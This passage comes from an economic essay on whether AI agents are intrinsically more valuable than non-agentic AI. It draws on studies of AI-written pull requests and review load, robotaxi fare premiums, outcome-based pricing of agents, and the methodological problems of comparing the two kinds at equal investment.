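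*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where this later work became a problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

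Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same at the time. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods estimated that starting to use AI raised output by only 14% and 18% on average, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

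The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests.

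Skipping human review saves attention overall only if the reviews weren't catching much. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The missing reviews may have caught few errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. But these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands a year later, in which case the company has only postponed the work.

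How much accuracy people add probably depends on what they are asked to do. In METR's first trial, developers who knew the code well rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and rewrote much of the rest, which suggests their judgment was improving the result. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but a busy reviewer who approves code without checking it causes delay and doesn't improve accuracy.

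Open-source projects also review a lot of AI-assisted code only lightly. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that developers had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more review in its sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many AI pull requests. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code without detectable AI use, likely in part because they have more to read.

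### From more code to more software

If agents save attention, developers should be able to finish more work. Cursor made its agent the default in a product that developers were already using, which provides a fairly clean test and better evidence about running in a loop than a comparison between different products. Cursor reports that a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the change. According to LeadDev, the study covered 24 organisations that used Cursor, and bug fixes and reversals did not become more common. However, merged pull requests don't measure attention. At the company described by He and colleagues, they doubled while people reviewed less of the code.

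*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to released software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding agents brought the total increase to 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. Compared with autocomplete alone, agents therefore doubled commits (2.8/1.4 = 2) but raised releases by only about 18% (1.3/1.1 = 1.18).

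Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as human review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the effort stays fixed and the code going into a stage increases by a factor of A, the stage's output increases by a factor of:

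[θ·A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the code it receives. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit is tighter than Amdahl's because people here don't move the time they save on coding into reviewing. The limit could loosen as AI improves. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't yet good at them.

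Autocomplete and agents also differ in investment, not only in agency. The autocomplete results come from 2022, while the agents used models from 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, the increase in commits became much larger after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, even though the product was already an agent. The autocomplete tool kept the same model during the study, and its effect did not grow. Some of the agents' lead over autocomplete therefore comes from three more years of spending on models.

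### Could non-agentic tools save the same attention?

A non-agentic tool requires human attention because someone has to judge its answers and act on them. More investment could reduce the attention each task takes.

Confidence scores, such as AlphaFold's, and automatic checks make answers easier to judge. In the checking example, replacing a $1 human check with a free, reliable checker would improve the measure 21-fold for single answers but only threefold for agent runs, making single answers better value again. Better checkers help most when there are many cheap attempts to check. Reliable checkers are hard to build, though. For example, a model wrote faulty tests for Agentless.

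Agents already depend on this kind of investment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a non-agentic classifier checks each action for signs of danger before it runs, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. The programmer Simon Willison notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases, but he still prefers it to constant requests for approval, which people stop reading. Better prediction therefore accounts for some of the attention that agents save, and a developer of non-agentic tools could use similar classifiers to screen answers.

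Fixed software can act on the answers when programmers know the steps in advance, as in Agentless. When each step depends on the last result in ways nobody can script, a person or an agent has to choose the next one. Better predictions don't remove that work, so the attention agents save by doing it is the part of the saving most likely to be intrinsic to agency.

The saving in attention should also be largest in long tasks. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But long tasks also produce more work to review, and in Demirer and colleagues' model, a given improvement increases software releases more if it comes at a later stage. A reliable automatic reviewer, which wouldn't have to be an agent, might therefore increase releases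 more than a faster coding agent would.

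## What do customers' payments for autonomous agents reveal, 2024–2026?

If agents save a lot of attention, customers should be willing to pay a good deal for them, but a purchase shows only that the customer was willing to pay at least the price. Someone who pays $20 a month for a coding agent might value it at $21 a month or at $2,000. The purchase also doesn't show which part of the product the customer wanted, since the subscription covers the model and the editor as well as the agent's ability to work alone.

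A choice between two similar products is more informative. Suppose a customer values an agent at w_A and a non-agentic rival at w_N, and their prices are p_A and p_N. The customer buys the agent only if w_A − p_A is at least as large as w_N − p_N, which means that:

w_A − w_N ≥ p_A − p_N

If the agent and its rival differ only in autonomy and the agent costs $5 more, everyone who buys the agent values autonomy at $5 or more, while those who buy the rival value it at $5 or less, and some of them may dislike it. The price gap is therefore a good estimate of autonomy's value to customers who are nearly indifferent between the two products, but not to the average customer.

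### A ride without a driver

Taxi rides are the closest real case. An Uber or Lyft driver who follows a navigation app is using a tool in Karnofsky's sense, while in a Waymo robotaxi the software drives the car. Both take the passenger to the same place, so the difference in fares is fairly close to a price for letting software act without approval.

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected quotes for nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco in spring 2025 and collected quotes again the following winter. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the winter averages.

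| | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −$0.74 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +$1.89 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +$1.03 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | $4.85 (31%) | $2.22 (13%) | −$2.63 |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | $5.99 (41%) | $4.22 (27%) | −$1.77 |

Most of the narrowing came from Uber and Lyft raising their prices. Some of that may have been seasonal, since the second round of quotes ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day. Waymo's median price, which a few very expensive rides can't distort, was 15% higher than Uber's and 33% higher than Lyft's (Obi, 2026).

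By October 2026 the premium had disappeared on at least one trip in another city. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) compared fares from central San Antonio to the airport and found that Waymo and Uber both cost about $24 and Lyft about $21. The Waymo ride took 31 minutes because Waymo doesn't use freeways there, while the usual drive takes about 15 minutes in light traffic.

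Passengers also value the time they lose on a slower ride. In experiments with Lyft, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) randomly varied waiting times and prices, and estimated that riders value their time at roughly $19 an hour. At that rate, 16 extra minutes are worth about $5, so choosing the Waymo at the same fare would be equivalent to paying about $5 more. People may mind time in a moving car less than time spent waiting for one, however. Most of the people KSAT spoke to at the airport said they would take the car with a driver if it was faster and the price was the same.

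Waymo's San Francisco customers accepted a similar disadvantage in spring 2025. Waymo had the longest waits of the three services, according to *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* in In Business Magazine. Its cars also did not go to the airport or use highways, the journalist Rani Molla reports in *As the race for autonomy heats up*. The fare premium therefore understates what customers gave up to ride in a Waymo.

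### Other reasons for the premium

Some riders were probably paying for novelty. Molla describes Waymo as popular with tourists, and an Obi executive attributed the premium partly to excitement about the technology. A Chinese robotaxi passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said the first ride was "purely out of curiosity".

Repeat purchases are better evidence, because curiosity should fade. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 regular Uber customers who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. Over the next six months, they averaged 25.3 rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo. About 16 were with Uber, and about 5 were with Waymo if they used Lyft as often as a year earlier. So they kept buying Waymo rides after the first one, but they were unusually heavy users who had chosen to try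 Waymo.

In the same data, these customers took 13.8% fewer Uber rides than a year earlier, while people in the same cities who never tried Waymo took 13.2% fewer. Most Waymo rides therefore seem not to have replaced Uber rides. If so, many passengers were choosing between taking a Waymo and taking a bus, walking or staying at home, and the gap between Waymo's fare and Uber's doesn't measure what autonomy was worth to them.

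Privacy is another reason. One man told KSAT that his son liked Waymo because he didn't enjoy talking to Uber drivers. This benefit comes from autonomy in the sense that there is no driver, but it has little to do with how well software chooses actions, and a company that buys an agent to process invoices wouldn't get it.

The cars differ too. Waymo has mainly used electric Jaguars, while an Uber customer gets whatever the driver owns. In August 2026 Waymo started charging for rides in a new minivan. Dnistran's *Waymo’s New Robotaxi Minivans Are Now Taking Paying Passengers* reports that riders will eventually be able to choose between the minivan and the Jaguar. If Waymo prices them differently, researchers could estimate how much of the premium comes from the car.

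Limited supply can produce a premium even if the average rider doesn't care who drives. Suppose 100 people want a ride, and the value they place on having no driver is spread evenly from +$10 to −$10, so that it averages zero. If Waymo has only 20 cars, it can charge $6 more than Uber and still fill them, because 20 riders value having no driver at $6 or more. To fill 40 cars, it has to cut the premium to $2. A growing fleet would therefore shrink the premium even if nobody changed their mind about autonomy. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in all its cities in May 2025, and about 1,000 in the San Francisco area alone by the winter.

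This may also explain why surveys seem to contradict the fares. In May 2022, Dua and Sheldon (2024), in *Consumer Preferences for Ride-Hailing*, asked 750 American ride-hailing users to choose between pairs of imaginary rides. The rides varied in price, time, type of vehicle and number of stops. Some cars had an ordinary driver, some drove themselves with a driver on board, and some had no driver. Because these features varied independently, Dua and Sheldon could estimate the effect of removing the driver separately from the effects of the other features, which no comparison of actual fares has done. Respondents wanted large discounts to ride without a driver, mainly because they worried about safety.

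Few of those people could have tried a driverless taxi in 2022, and attitudes may have changed since. Obi found that 63% of respondents were comfortable with autonomous vehicles in its winter survey, up from 35% the previous spring. But the two surveys covered different places, so the real change may be smaller. Even in the spring survey, 42.7% said they would pay up to $10 more for a Waymo. A premium is possible when many people would pay extra, even if many others would need a discount.

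Demand for self-driving private cars is similarly divided. In *Are consumers willing to pay to let cars drive for them?*, Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2016), who also asked about hypothetical purchases, found that their sample split about evenly into people with high, modest and no demand for automation. They estimated that the average American household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. On these figures, full automation adds only $1,400, so most of the value comes from features that still require a driver.

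Passengers also don't always compare prices. According to Jalopnik's *Here's What Consumer Reports Found Out*, Consumer Reports had volunteers check Uber and Lyft fares for the same trips at about the same time. The median gap between the highest and lowest quotes was 42.4%, larger than any of Waymo's average premiums in the table. Uber replied that demand can change within seconds. The inequality above holds only for customers who know both prices. Someone who opens only the Waymo app may pay $5 more without preferring a driverless car.

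Customers' choices in Austin and Atlanta would have provided much better evidence than Obi's averages if Uber's app had shown robotaxis and human-driven rides side by side, with a price for each. Customers in both cities can currently get a Waymo only through that app. They can ask for one, but they get a human driver if no Waymo is nearby. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Uber offered to list robotaxis as a separate option and that Waymo declined.

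### Who pays for the rest of the ride?

Fares can also be misleading because investors cover part of the cost. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had an unaudited operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Infobae also gives Waymo's revenue as $372 million, but that is probably the whole division's. Waymo provides a little over 500,000 paid rides a week, which at $20 each would bring in about $130 million a quarter.

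The loss includes research, expansion and Alphabet's other ventures, so it doesn't prove that Waymo sells each ride below cost. But the cars are expensive to run. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that they drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

Tesla's prices are an even worse guide to the value of autonomy. Its San Francisco rides averaged $8.17 in Obi's winter data, less than half Waymo's price, although each car still had an employee on board. Passengers waited nearly 16 minutes on average. Molla concludes in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that Tesla was trying to attract customers more than make a profit, as Uber and Lyft once did. In China, one passenger reported paying seven or eight yuan for a ride with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, that would have cost about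 30 in a taxi. Another mentioned coupons for 30% or 40% off.

A low price can, however, be a sign that autonomy is working. Consumer Reports estimated that Uber and Lyft keep between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. If that holds in San Francisco, the driver gets about $9 to $10 of an average Uber fare of $17.47. Some of that covers the car and fuel, and the rest pays for the driver's attention. Once robotaxi companies compete with one another, they should pass some of the saving on to passengers. A driverless ride could then cost less than an Uber because agents have a large advantage, so economists can't infer the size of that advantage from the fare alone.

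Robotaxis also have drawbacks for people other than their customers. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise finding that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber* adds that drivers' hourly earnings fell in four cities with Waymo while the national median rose by 1%, but researchers cautioned that such data can't show that robotaxis were the cause. Infobae also mentions that dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta, and that people complained of Waymos driving past stopped school buses in Austin. The fare doesn't reflect how these incidents affect residents and children, who weren't party to the sale.

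### Price lists for coding agents

Coding agents have no equivalent of the Uber ride, an otherwise similar product that differs mainly in autonomy. Their list prices are also hard to interpret. Cognition charged teams $500 a month for its coding agent Devin when it opened general sales in December 2024, and in April 2025 it introduced a plan that started at $20. The change mainly made Devin cheaper to try, because the entry price fell by 96% while the price of a unit of work rose from $2 to $2.25.

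By mid-2025, paid individual plans cost $10 to $39 a month for GitHub Copilot and $20 to $200 for both Cursor and the Anthropic plans that included Claude Code. The more expensive plans mostly offered more use of the same features, so a developer who moved from a $20 plan to a $200 plan valued the extra use at $180 a month or more. Such upgrades are indirect evidence of demand for agents, because an agent working in a loop uses up an allowance much faster than a chatbot answering questions.

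These subscriptions bundle agents with other tools. Copilot and Cursor sell autocomplete, chat and an agent together, and Claude Code comes with Anthropic's chatbot. Suppose one customer values the chatbot at $18 a month and the agent at $5, while another values them at $2 and $30. If the bundle costs $20, both buy it, and the seller records two identical sales. Even accurate revenue figures for these plans therefore can't show whether customers spend more on agents than on assistants. The revenue figures that private companies announce or leak are also usually unaudited.

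In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed charging much higher prices: $2,000 a month for an agent for well-paid office workers, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does PhD-level research. These were only plans, so they don't show that any customer thought an agent was worth that much.

### Paying only for solved cases

Customer-service companies have tried charging for each case the AI resolves, which is a more revealing method. Intercom charged $0.99 per resolved case for its agent, Fin. Salesforce initially charged $2 per conversation for Agentforce, whether or not the agent solved the problem. If an agent resolves 60% of conversations, that price comes to $3.33 per resolved case.

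In May 2026 Zendesk announced that it would charge only for cases its AI had resolved, with a separate AI model verifying each resolution. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* quotes a Zendesk executive who urged customers to think of agents as "a unit of labor".

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that some major customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's AI completed tasks such as handling support requests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) notes that the report relied on a single unnamed source. It also says Salesforce now negotiates some contracts that base the fee on how much its agents increase sales or cut costs.

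A seller who accepts such terms needs a reasonably reliable product. If each attempt costs the seller c and succeeds with probability r, the seller has to charge at least c/r per success to break even. For example, if an attempt costs $0.30, the minimum price is $0.50 for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and $1.50 for one that succeeds 20% of the time. Customers will pay at most roughly what it would cost to have a person handle the same case. The actual price falls between these two limits, depending on competition.

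Customers are comparing the agent with an employee, so their payments show that it is worth more to them than its price and probably that it is cheaper than a person. The payments don't show that it is better than a non-agentic system.

Some of these "agents" may not be agentic. A bot that only answers a question about opening hours from a help page takes no action for the customer. Vendors that charge per resolved case count that answer as one sale, just as they would if the bot had looked up an order, found that the parcel was lost and sent a replacement.

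Sellers also define success differently. According to TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*, HubSpot charges if the customer doesn't take the case to a human within 72 hours, and Zendesk's formula includes a 72-hour quiet period. But customers who give up in frustration also go quiet. If a company pays $1 for each of 600 cases that went quiet, and 150 of those customers had given up, it has paid $1.33 for each solved case. Zendesk's verification model might reject such cases, but Zendesk controls the model and earns more when the model approves more cases.

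Contracts based on sales or savings are even harder to settle. The payments company Stripe warned that an increase in sales could come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers could dispute whether the software caused it.

Few software companies have taken on this risk. Of the 65 large software companies and newer AI competitors in an analysis published by Mondaq, only 4 charged entirely by outcome. Another 8 shared the risk with their customers, and at the remaining 53 the customer paid whether or not the software achieved anything. All 4 sold customer service or similar support, where it is relatively easy to check whether a case is closed. According to the analysis, buyer and seller may not agree on whether an agent's code is correct or valuable. The companies were not a random sample, but none of the coding agents prominent in discussions of agency was priced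 entirely by outcome.

The lack of such pricing means that most payments for agents reflect what buyers expected when they signed the contract, and those expectations could be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have paid for it. But the lack of such pricing doesn't mean that coding agents fail, since a seller with a good product may still refuse to let the customer decide whether it worked.

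### Trial budgets and profit

Companies also buy agents to find out whether they work. A firm might think an agent has only a 10% chance of saving it $1 million and will otherwise be useless. A trial is then worth up to $100,000 to the firm, so paying $50,000 for one is sensible even though it will probably end in cancellation. If many firms reason this way, sales of agents can grow quickly even if most of the agents turn out not to be useful.

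Surveys of profit provide a partial check. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey therefore gives no sign yet that the growth in agents has spread the financial benefits to more companies, though profits may take time to appear and competition may pass many of the gains on to customers. McKinsey also sells advice about AI, and its respondents were judging their own projects.

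Cancellations would be useful evidence because a customer who leaves has usually learned what the product is worth to them, but the best-known figure is a forecast. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Even a measured cancellation rate would need to be compared with the rate for non-agentic AI projects, since companies abandon plenty of ordinary software too.

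### Going back to fixed rules

Some companies are trying to use agents less often. Pegasystems, which sells business software, uses language models mainly when designing a process and tries to avoid calling them each time the process runs. It charges customers a flat rate. Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that once AI has worked out how to handle a case, ordinary business rules can repeat the procedure, so customers don't have to pay for an agent every time.

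Suppose a shop handles 10,000 similar refunds a year. An agent that reasons through each one at $0.50 costs $5,000. If an agent works out and tests a set of rules for $500, and fixed software applies them at $0.01 per refund, the total is $600. The second system is non-agentic in daily use, though a person or an agent would still need to handle refunds that the rules don't cover.

Pegasystems has an interest in promoting this approach, and TechTarget doesn't say how many of its customers have saved money. But the example shows that revenue can overstate or understate the value of agency. While the shop pays an agent for every refund, its $5,000 bill includes a lot of work that non-agentic software could do for $100. After the switch, its spending on agents falls by 90%, even though an agent did the hardest part.

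## Why is a comparison at equal investment so hard to make?

Prices show what customers pay for today's agents, and equal-budget tests show how today's models perform with and without a loop. Neither measures V_N(I_A), the value that non-agentic AI would have if it had received the agents' investment. Similarly, doctors can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Medical trials get around this by giving the drug to some patients at random and comparing their average outcome with that of the other patients. This method doesn't work for AI because there are only two kinds of technology to compare, and investors did not choose between them at random.

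### Money follows expected merit

Investors fund what they expect to work, and many of them have seen test results and sales figures that outsiders haven't, so their spending on agents is some evidence that agents are better. But investors also copy one another, which weakens that evidence.

Suppose each investor has private information that points to the better technology 60% of the time, and they choose in turn, after seeing what earlier investors chose. If the first two choose agents, a third whose own information favours non-agentic AI will reasonably think the first two investors' information outweighs their own and choose agents too, as will everyone after that. If a hundred investors choose this way, their decisions reflect the information of only two, and the chance that agents are the better technology is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If all hundred had decided alone, the majority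 would have been right about 97% of the time. Anyone who treats the copied decisions as independent will be too confident that agents are better.

Investors can also follow the crowd for good reasons that have nothing to do with merit. Arthur imagined an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Once most of them drive on one side, everyone else should too, even though that side is no better than the other.

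Estimates of what more money would achieve can also be biased when they rely on past spending. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined a well-known estimate of how fast language-model algorithms have improved. The estimate used the size, training data and accuracy of published models, but not the quality of each developer's methods. If developers with better methods also use more data, the analysis wrongly attributes gains from those methods to the data.

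Whitfill simulated a world in which algorithms improved by 45% a year. The estimated improvement was only 16.5% a year when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), but 93% when they went with less data (a correlation of −0.5). Both cases are plausible. The second could arise because a company with better methods may be able to beat its rivals without much data.

The same error could bias estimates of V_N(I_A) in either direction. If money went to designs that were already better, past data exaggerate what money achieves, and the intrinsic part looks too small. If good designs needed less money, past data understate what money achieves, and the intrinsic part looks too large. Whitfill found a hint of the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed imply that ten times as much data cuts the error due to limited data by 57%, while the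 estimate from published models implies only 9%. Whitfill warns that the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

Weapons production in the Second World War avoids this problem because governments ordered weapons out of need, not because the technology looked promising. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses these orders to separate the effect of producers' growing experience from that of technological progress made elsewhere. The two contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. A funder who credited the whole fall to production would therefore have overestimated the effect of further orders by about a factor of two.

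The economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied American aircraft plants in the Second World War, using changes in military strategy as an outside shock to demand. Productivity gains were concentrated in plants that were short of capacity. So an effect of money measured in one group may not apply to another, such as a new laboratory that is still hiring.

### One model serves both kinds

Developers can turn a pretrained model into an agent or into a system that only gives advice, so they can't say how much of the pretraining cost belongs to each. A sheep farmer has the same difficulty dividing the cost of feed between wool and mutton. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining costs 60 units, making an agent from the result costs another 40, and making an adviser costs another 10.

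| Pretraining counts as a cost of | Agentic investment | Non-agentic investment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 100 | 10 |
| Both, in full | 100 | 70 |
| Both, half each | 70 | 40 |
| Non-agentic AI only | 40 | 70 |

Counting pretraining only as an investment in agents makes non-agentic AI look badly underfunded, and so exaggerates how much of the gap is due to investment. Counting it only as an investment in non-agentic AI makes non-agentic AI look better funded than it is, and so understates how much is due to investment.

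Credit is hard to divide among a system's components because their separate contributions don't combine to equal the total gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a series of improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would need 21.7 times less computing power than an older one, but it actually needed 7.9 times less.

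Spillovers further complicate the comparison. Writing V_N(I) and V_A(I) assumes that the value of non-agentic AI and the value of agents each depend only on their own investment. Vaccine trials have a similar problem, because unvaccinated people are safer when their vaccinated neighbours can't infect them, so a simple comparison of the two groups understates the vaccine's effect. Suppose a grant for better predictors raises V_N by 10 and also raises V_A by 6, because agents use the new predictors. The gap narrows by only 4, so someone who looks only at the gap will think the grant achieved less than half of what it did, and will overestimate the intrinsic part of the gap.

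Energy economists make the same kind of judgement when they decide how much of one industry's experience to count as another's. For example, Yeh and Rubin (2011) note in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* that experience of capturing carbon in the oil and gas industries may directly help power stations capture it.

### No common unit

Even if agentic and non-agentic AI shared no investment, "equal investment" could mean equal dollars, computing power, data or years of research. Giving an agent the same investment as AlphaFold 2 could mean a few weeks of computing or more than $13 billion, depending on whether we count the laboratory work that produced AlphaFold's data.

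The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three versions of the transformer by parameter count, number of operations and speed, and finds that their order changes with the measure. One reason is that some models have an enormous number of parameters but use only a few of them for each input, so they look wasteful by parameter count but efficient by number of operations.

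Researchers sometimes combine computing power and better algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this quantity but acknowledges that it ignores the difference between serial and parallel computing. An agent's work is mostly serial, because each step needs the result of the last, while a model can write fifty independent answers at once. Comparing the two at equal total computing power therefore overstates how useful agents are when the user needs an answer quickly.

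Research spending and deployment spending also have different effects. Jamasb (2007) estimated how much each had improved a range of electricity generation technologies. Research generally had the larger effect, and deployment was not the main driver at any stage of development. According to Yeh and Rubin, Jamasb also found that one was a poor substitute for the other. Agents have had both, since their developers can learn from millions of sessions with paying users, while Scientist AI has had only research. A comparison that matches only research budgets leaves out what agents gained from use, and so overstates their intrinsic advantage.

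Researchers can at least match budgets in several units and check whether the ranking stays the same. Dong and Shigida matched budgets in dollars and in model calls, and independent answers did better in both comparisons.

### A forecast and a finished task

The two kinds of AI also produce different things. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, of which 5 will break down this year at a cost of $10,000 each. Servicing a machine beforehand costs $1,000 and prevents the breakdown. Without a forecast, the cheapest plan is to service none and lose $50,000. If a perfect predictor identifies the 5 machines and the staff service them, the factory spends $5,000, so the forecast is worth $45,000. If the staff ignore half the warnings, the average cost is $27,500 and the same forecast is worth only $22,500.

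An agent that makes the same forecast and books the mechanic itself saves the full $45,000. The predictor would score zero on completed repairs, although it supplied at least half of the value. A fair comparison has to specify who acts on the forecast, how reliably they do so and what their time costs.

The choice of benchmark tasks affects how useful agency appears. Dong and Shigida point out that agents have done well on software benchmarks that require finding files, editing them and testing repeatedly. Scores on these benchmarks are good evidence about that kind of work, but an average over benchmarks that agent developers designed or chose will exaggerate how often agency helps.

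The choice of tasks can bias the comparison. In three of the four tasks in Wiedmann and colleagues' benchmark for agents in science, a specialist model beats the language model answering alone, so an agent can gain by finding and using the specialist. These tasks suit the benchmark's purpose, which was to study how an agent's set-up affects its results, but they would be a poor sample for estimating how often scientists need an agent. A benchmark of pure forecasting would be biased against agents, because a system would get no credit for preventing a breakdown it predicted.

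### Predictors that become agents

Wiedmann and colleagues score an agent by how much of the gap it closes between the language model and the specialist:

(S − B) / (R − B)

B is the language model's score when it answers alone, R is the score of the non-agentic specialist model, and S is the agent's score. The agent closes (S − B) / (R − B) of the gap between the language model and the specialist. If B is 0.2, R is 0.8 and S is 0.65, the agent closes 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%, of the gap. A result of 1 means the agent did as well as the specialist.

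In one galaxy task, the agent is supposed to use AstroCLIP, a specialist model that estimates distances from images. The agent prepares the images and runs the software, but AstroCLIP makes the estimates, which the language model can't do. A table of results would still list the success under agents. Investment can be attributed to agents in the same way, if someone counts the cost of a predictor as spending on the agent that now uses it.

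Reclassifying a system as an agent can widen the apparent gap even when no system improves. Suppose that three non-agentic systems are worth 30, 50 and 70, and two agents are worth 80 and 90. The averages are 50 and 85, a gap of 35. A developer then puts the best non-agentic system in a loop, which makes it an agent but adds no value. The averages are now 40 and 80, and the gap has grown to 40.

An agentic system can also become non-agentic, as when the shop in the earlier example replaced its refund agent with fixed rules. Developers seem to put predictors into loops more often than they replace agents with rules, so the usual error probably favours agents. Researchers can avoid this error by giving both sides the same predictors, as Malik and colleagues did in *MADE*, and measuring only what the agent adds.

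### The answer can change with scale

A further problem is that the intrinsic part may not be a single number. In the earlier example, agentic AI was worth 80 after 100 units of investment, while non-agentic AI was worth 50 after 10 units and would be worth 65 after 100. Now suppose agentic AI was worth only 40 after its first 10 units.

| Investment | Agentic AI | Non-agentic AI | Agents' advantage |
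|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 100 | 80 | 65 | +15 |

The observed gap is still 80 − 50 = 30. The earlier formula compares the two at the agents' level of investment:

30 = [V_A(100) − V_N(100)] + [V_N(100) − V_N(10)] = 15 + 15

An equally valid formula compares them at the lower level:

30 = [V_A(10) − V_N(10)] + [V_A(100) − V_A(10)] = −10 + 40

The intrinsic part is therefore +15 at high investment and −10 at low investment. The figures differ because they compare the systems at different budgets, not because of measurement error. A funder who might bring non-agentic AI up to the agents' budget needs the high-investment figure. At low investment the non-agentic system is worth more, so a company with 10 units to spend should build that one. If each system's value rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in investment, agents become more valuable at about 25 units.

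Labour economists know this as a problem of choosing a baseline. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for splitting a wage gap into a part due to differences such as years of experience and a part due to different pay for the same experience. Suppose men average 20 years of experience and earn $10 an hour plus $1 for each year, while women average 10 years and earn $12 an hour plus $0.50 for each year. Men then average $30 an hour and women $17, a gap of $13.

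With 20 years of experience, the average woman would earn $22. By that calculation, experience explains $5 of the gap and leaves $8 unexplained. But a man with 10 years would earn $20, so by this second calculation experience explains $10 and leaves $3. Economists sometimes average the two results. In the AI example, investment corresponds to experience, and the intrinsic part corresponds to the unexplained difference in pay. The average there is +2.5, which helps neither the funder nor the company.

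The unexplained part of a wage gap includes the effect of anything the economist failed to measure, so not all of it is discrimination. The intrinsic part of agents' lead likewise includes the effect of every unmeasured investment, such as supporting software and customers' habits. If agents have had more of these, their intrinsic advantage will look larger than it is.

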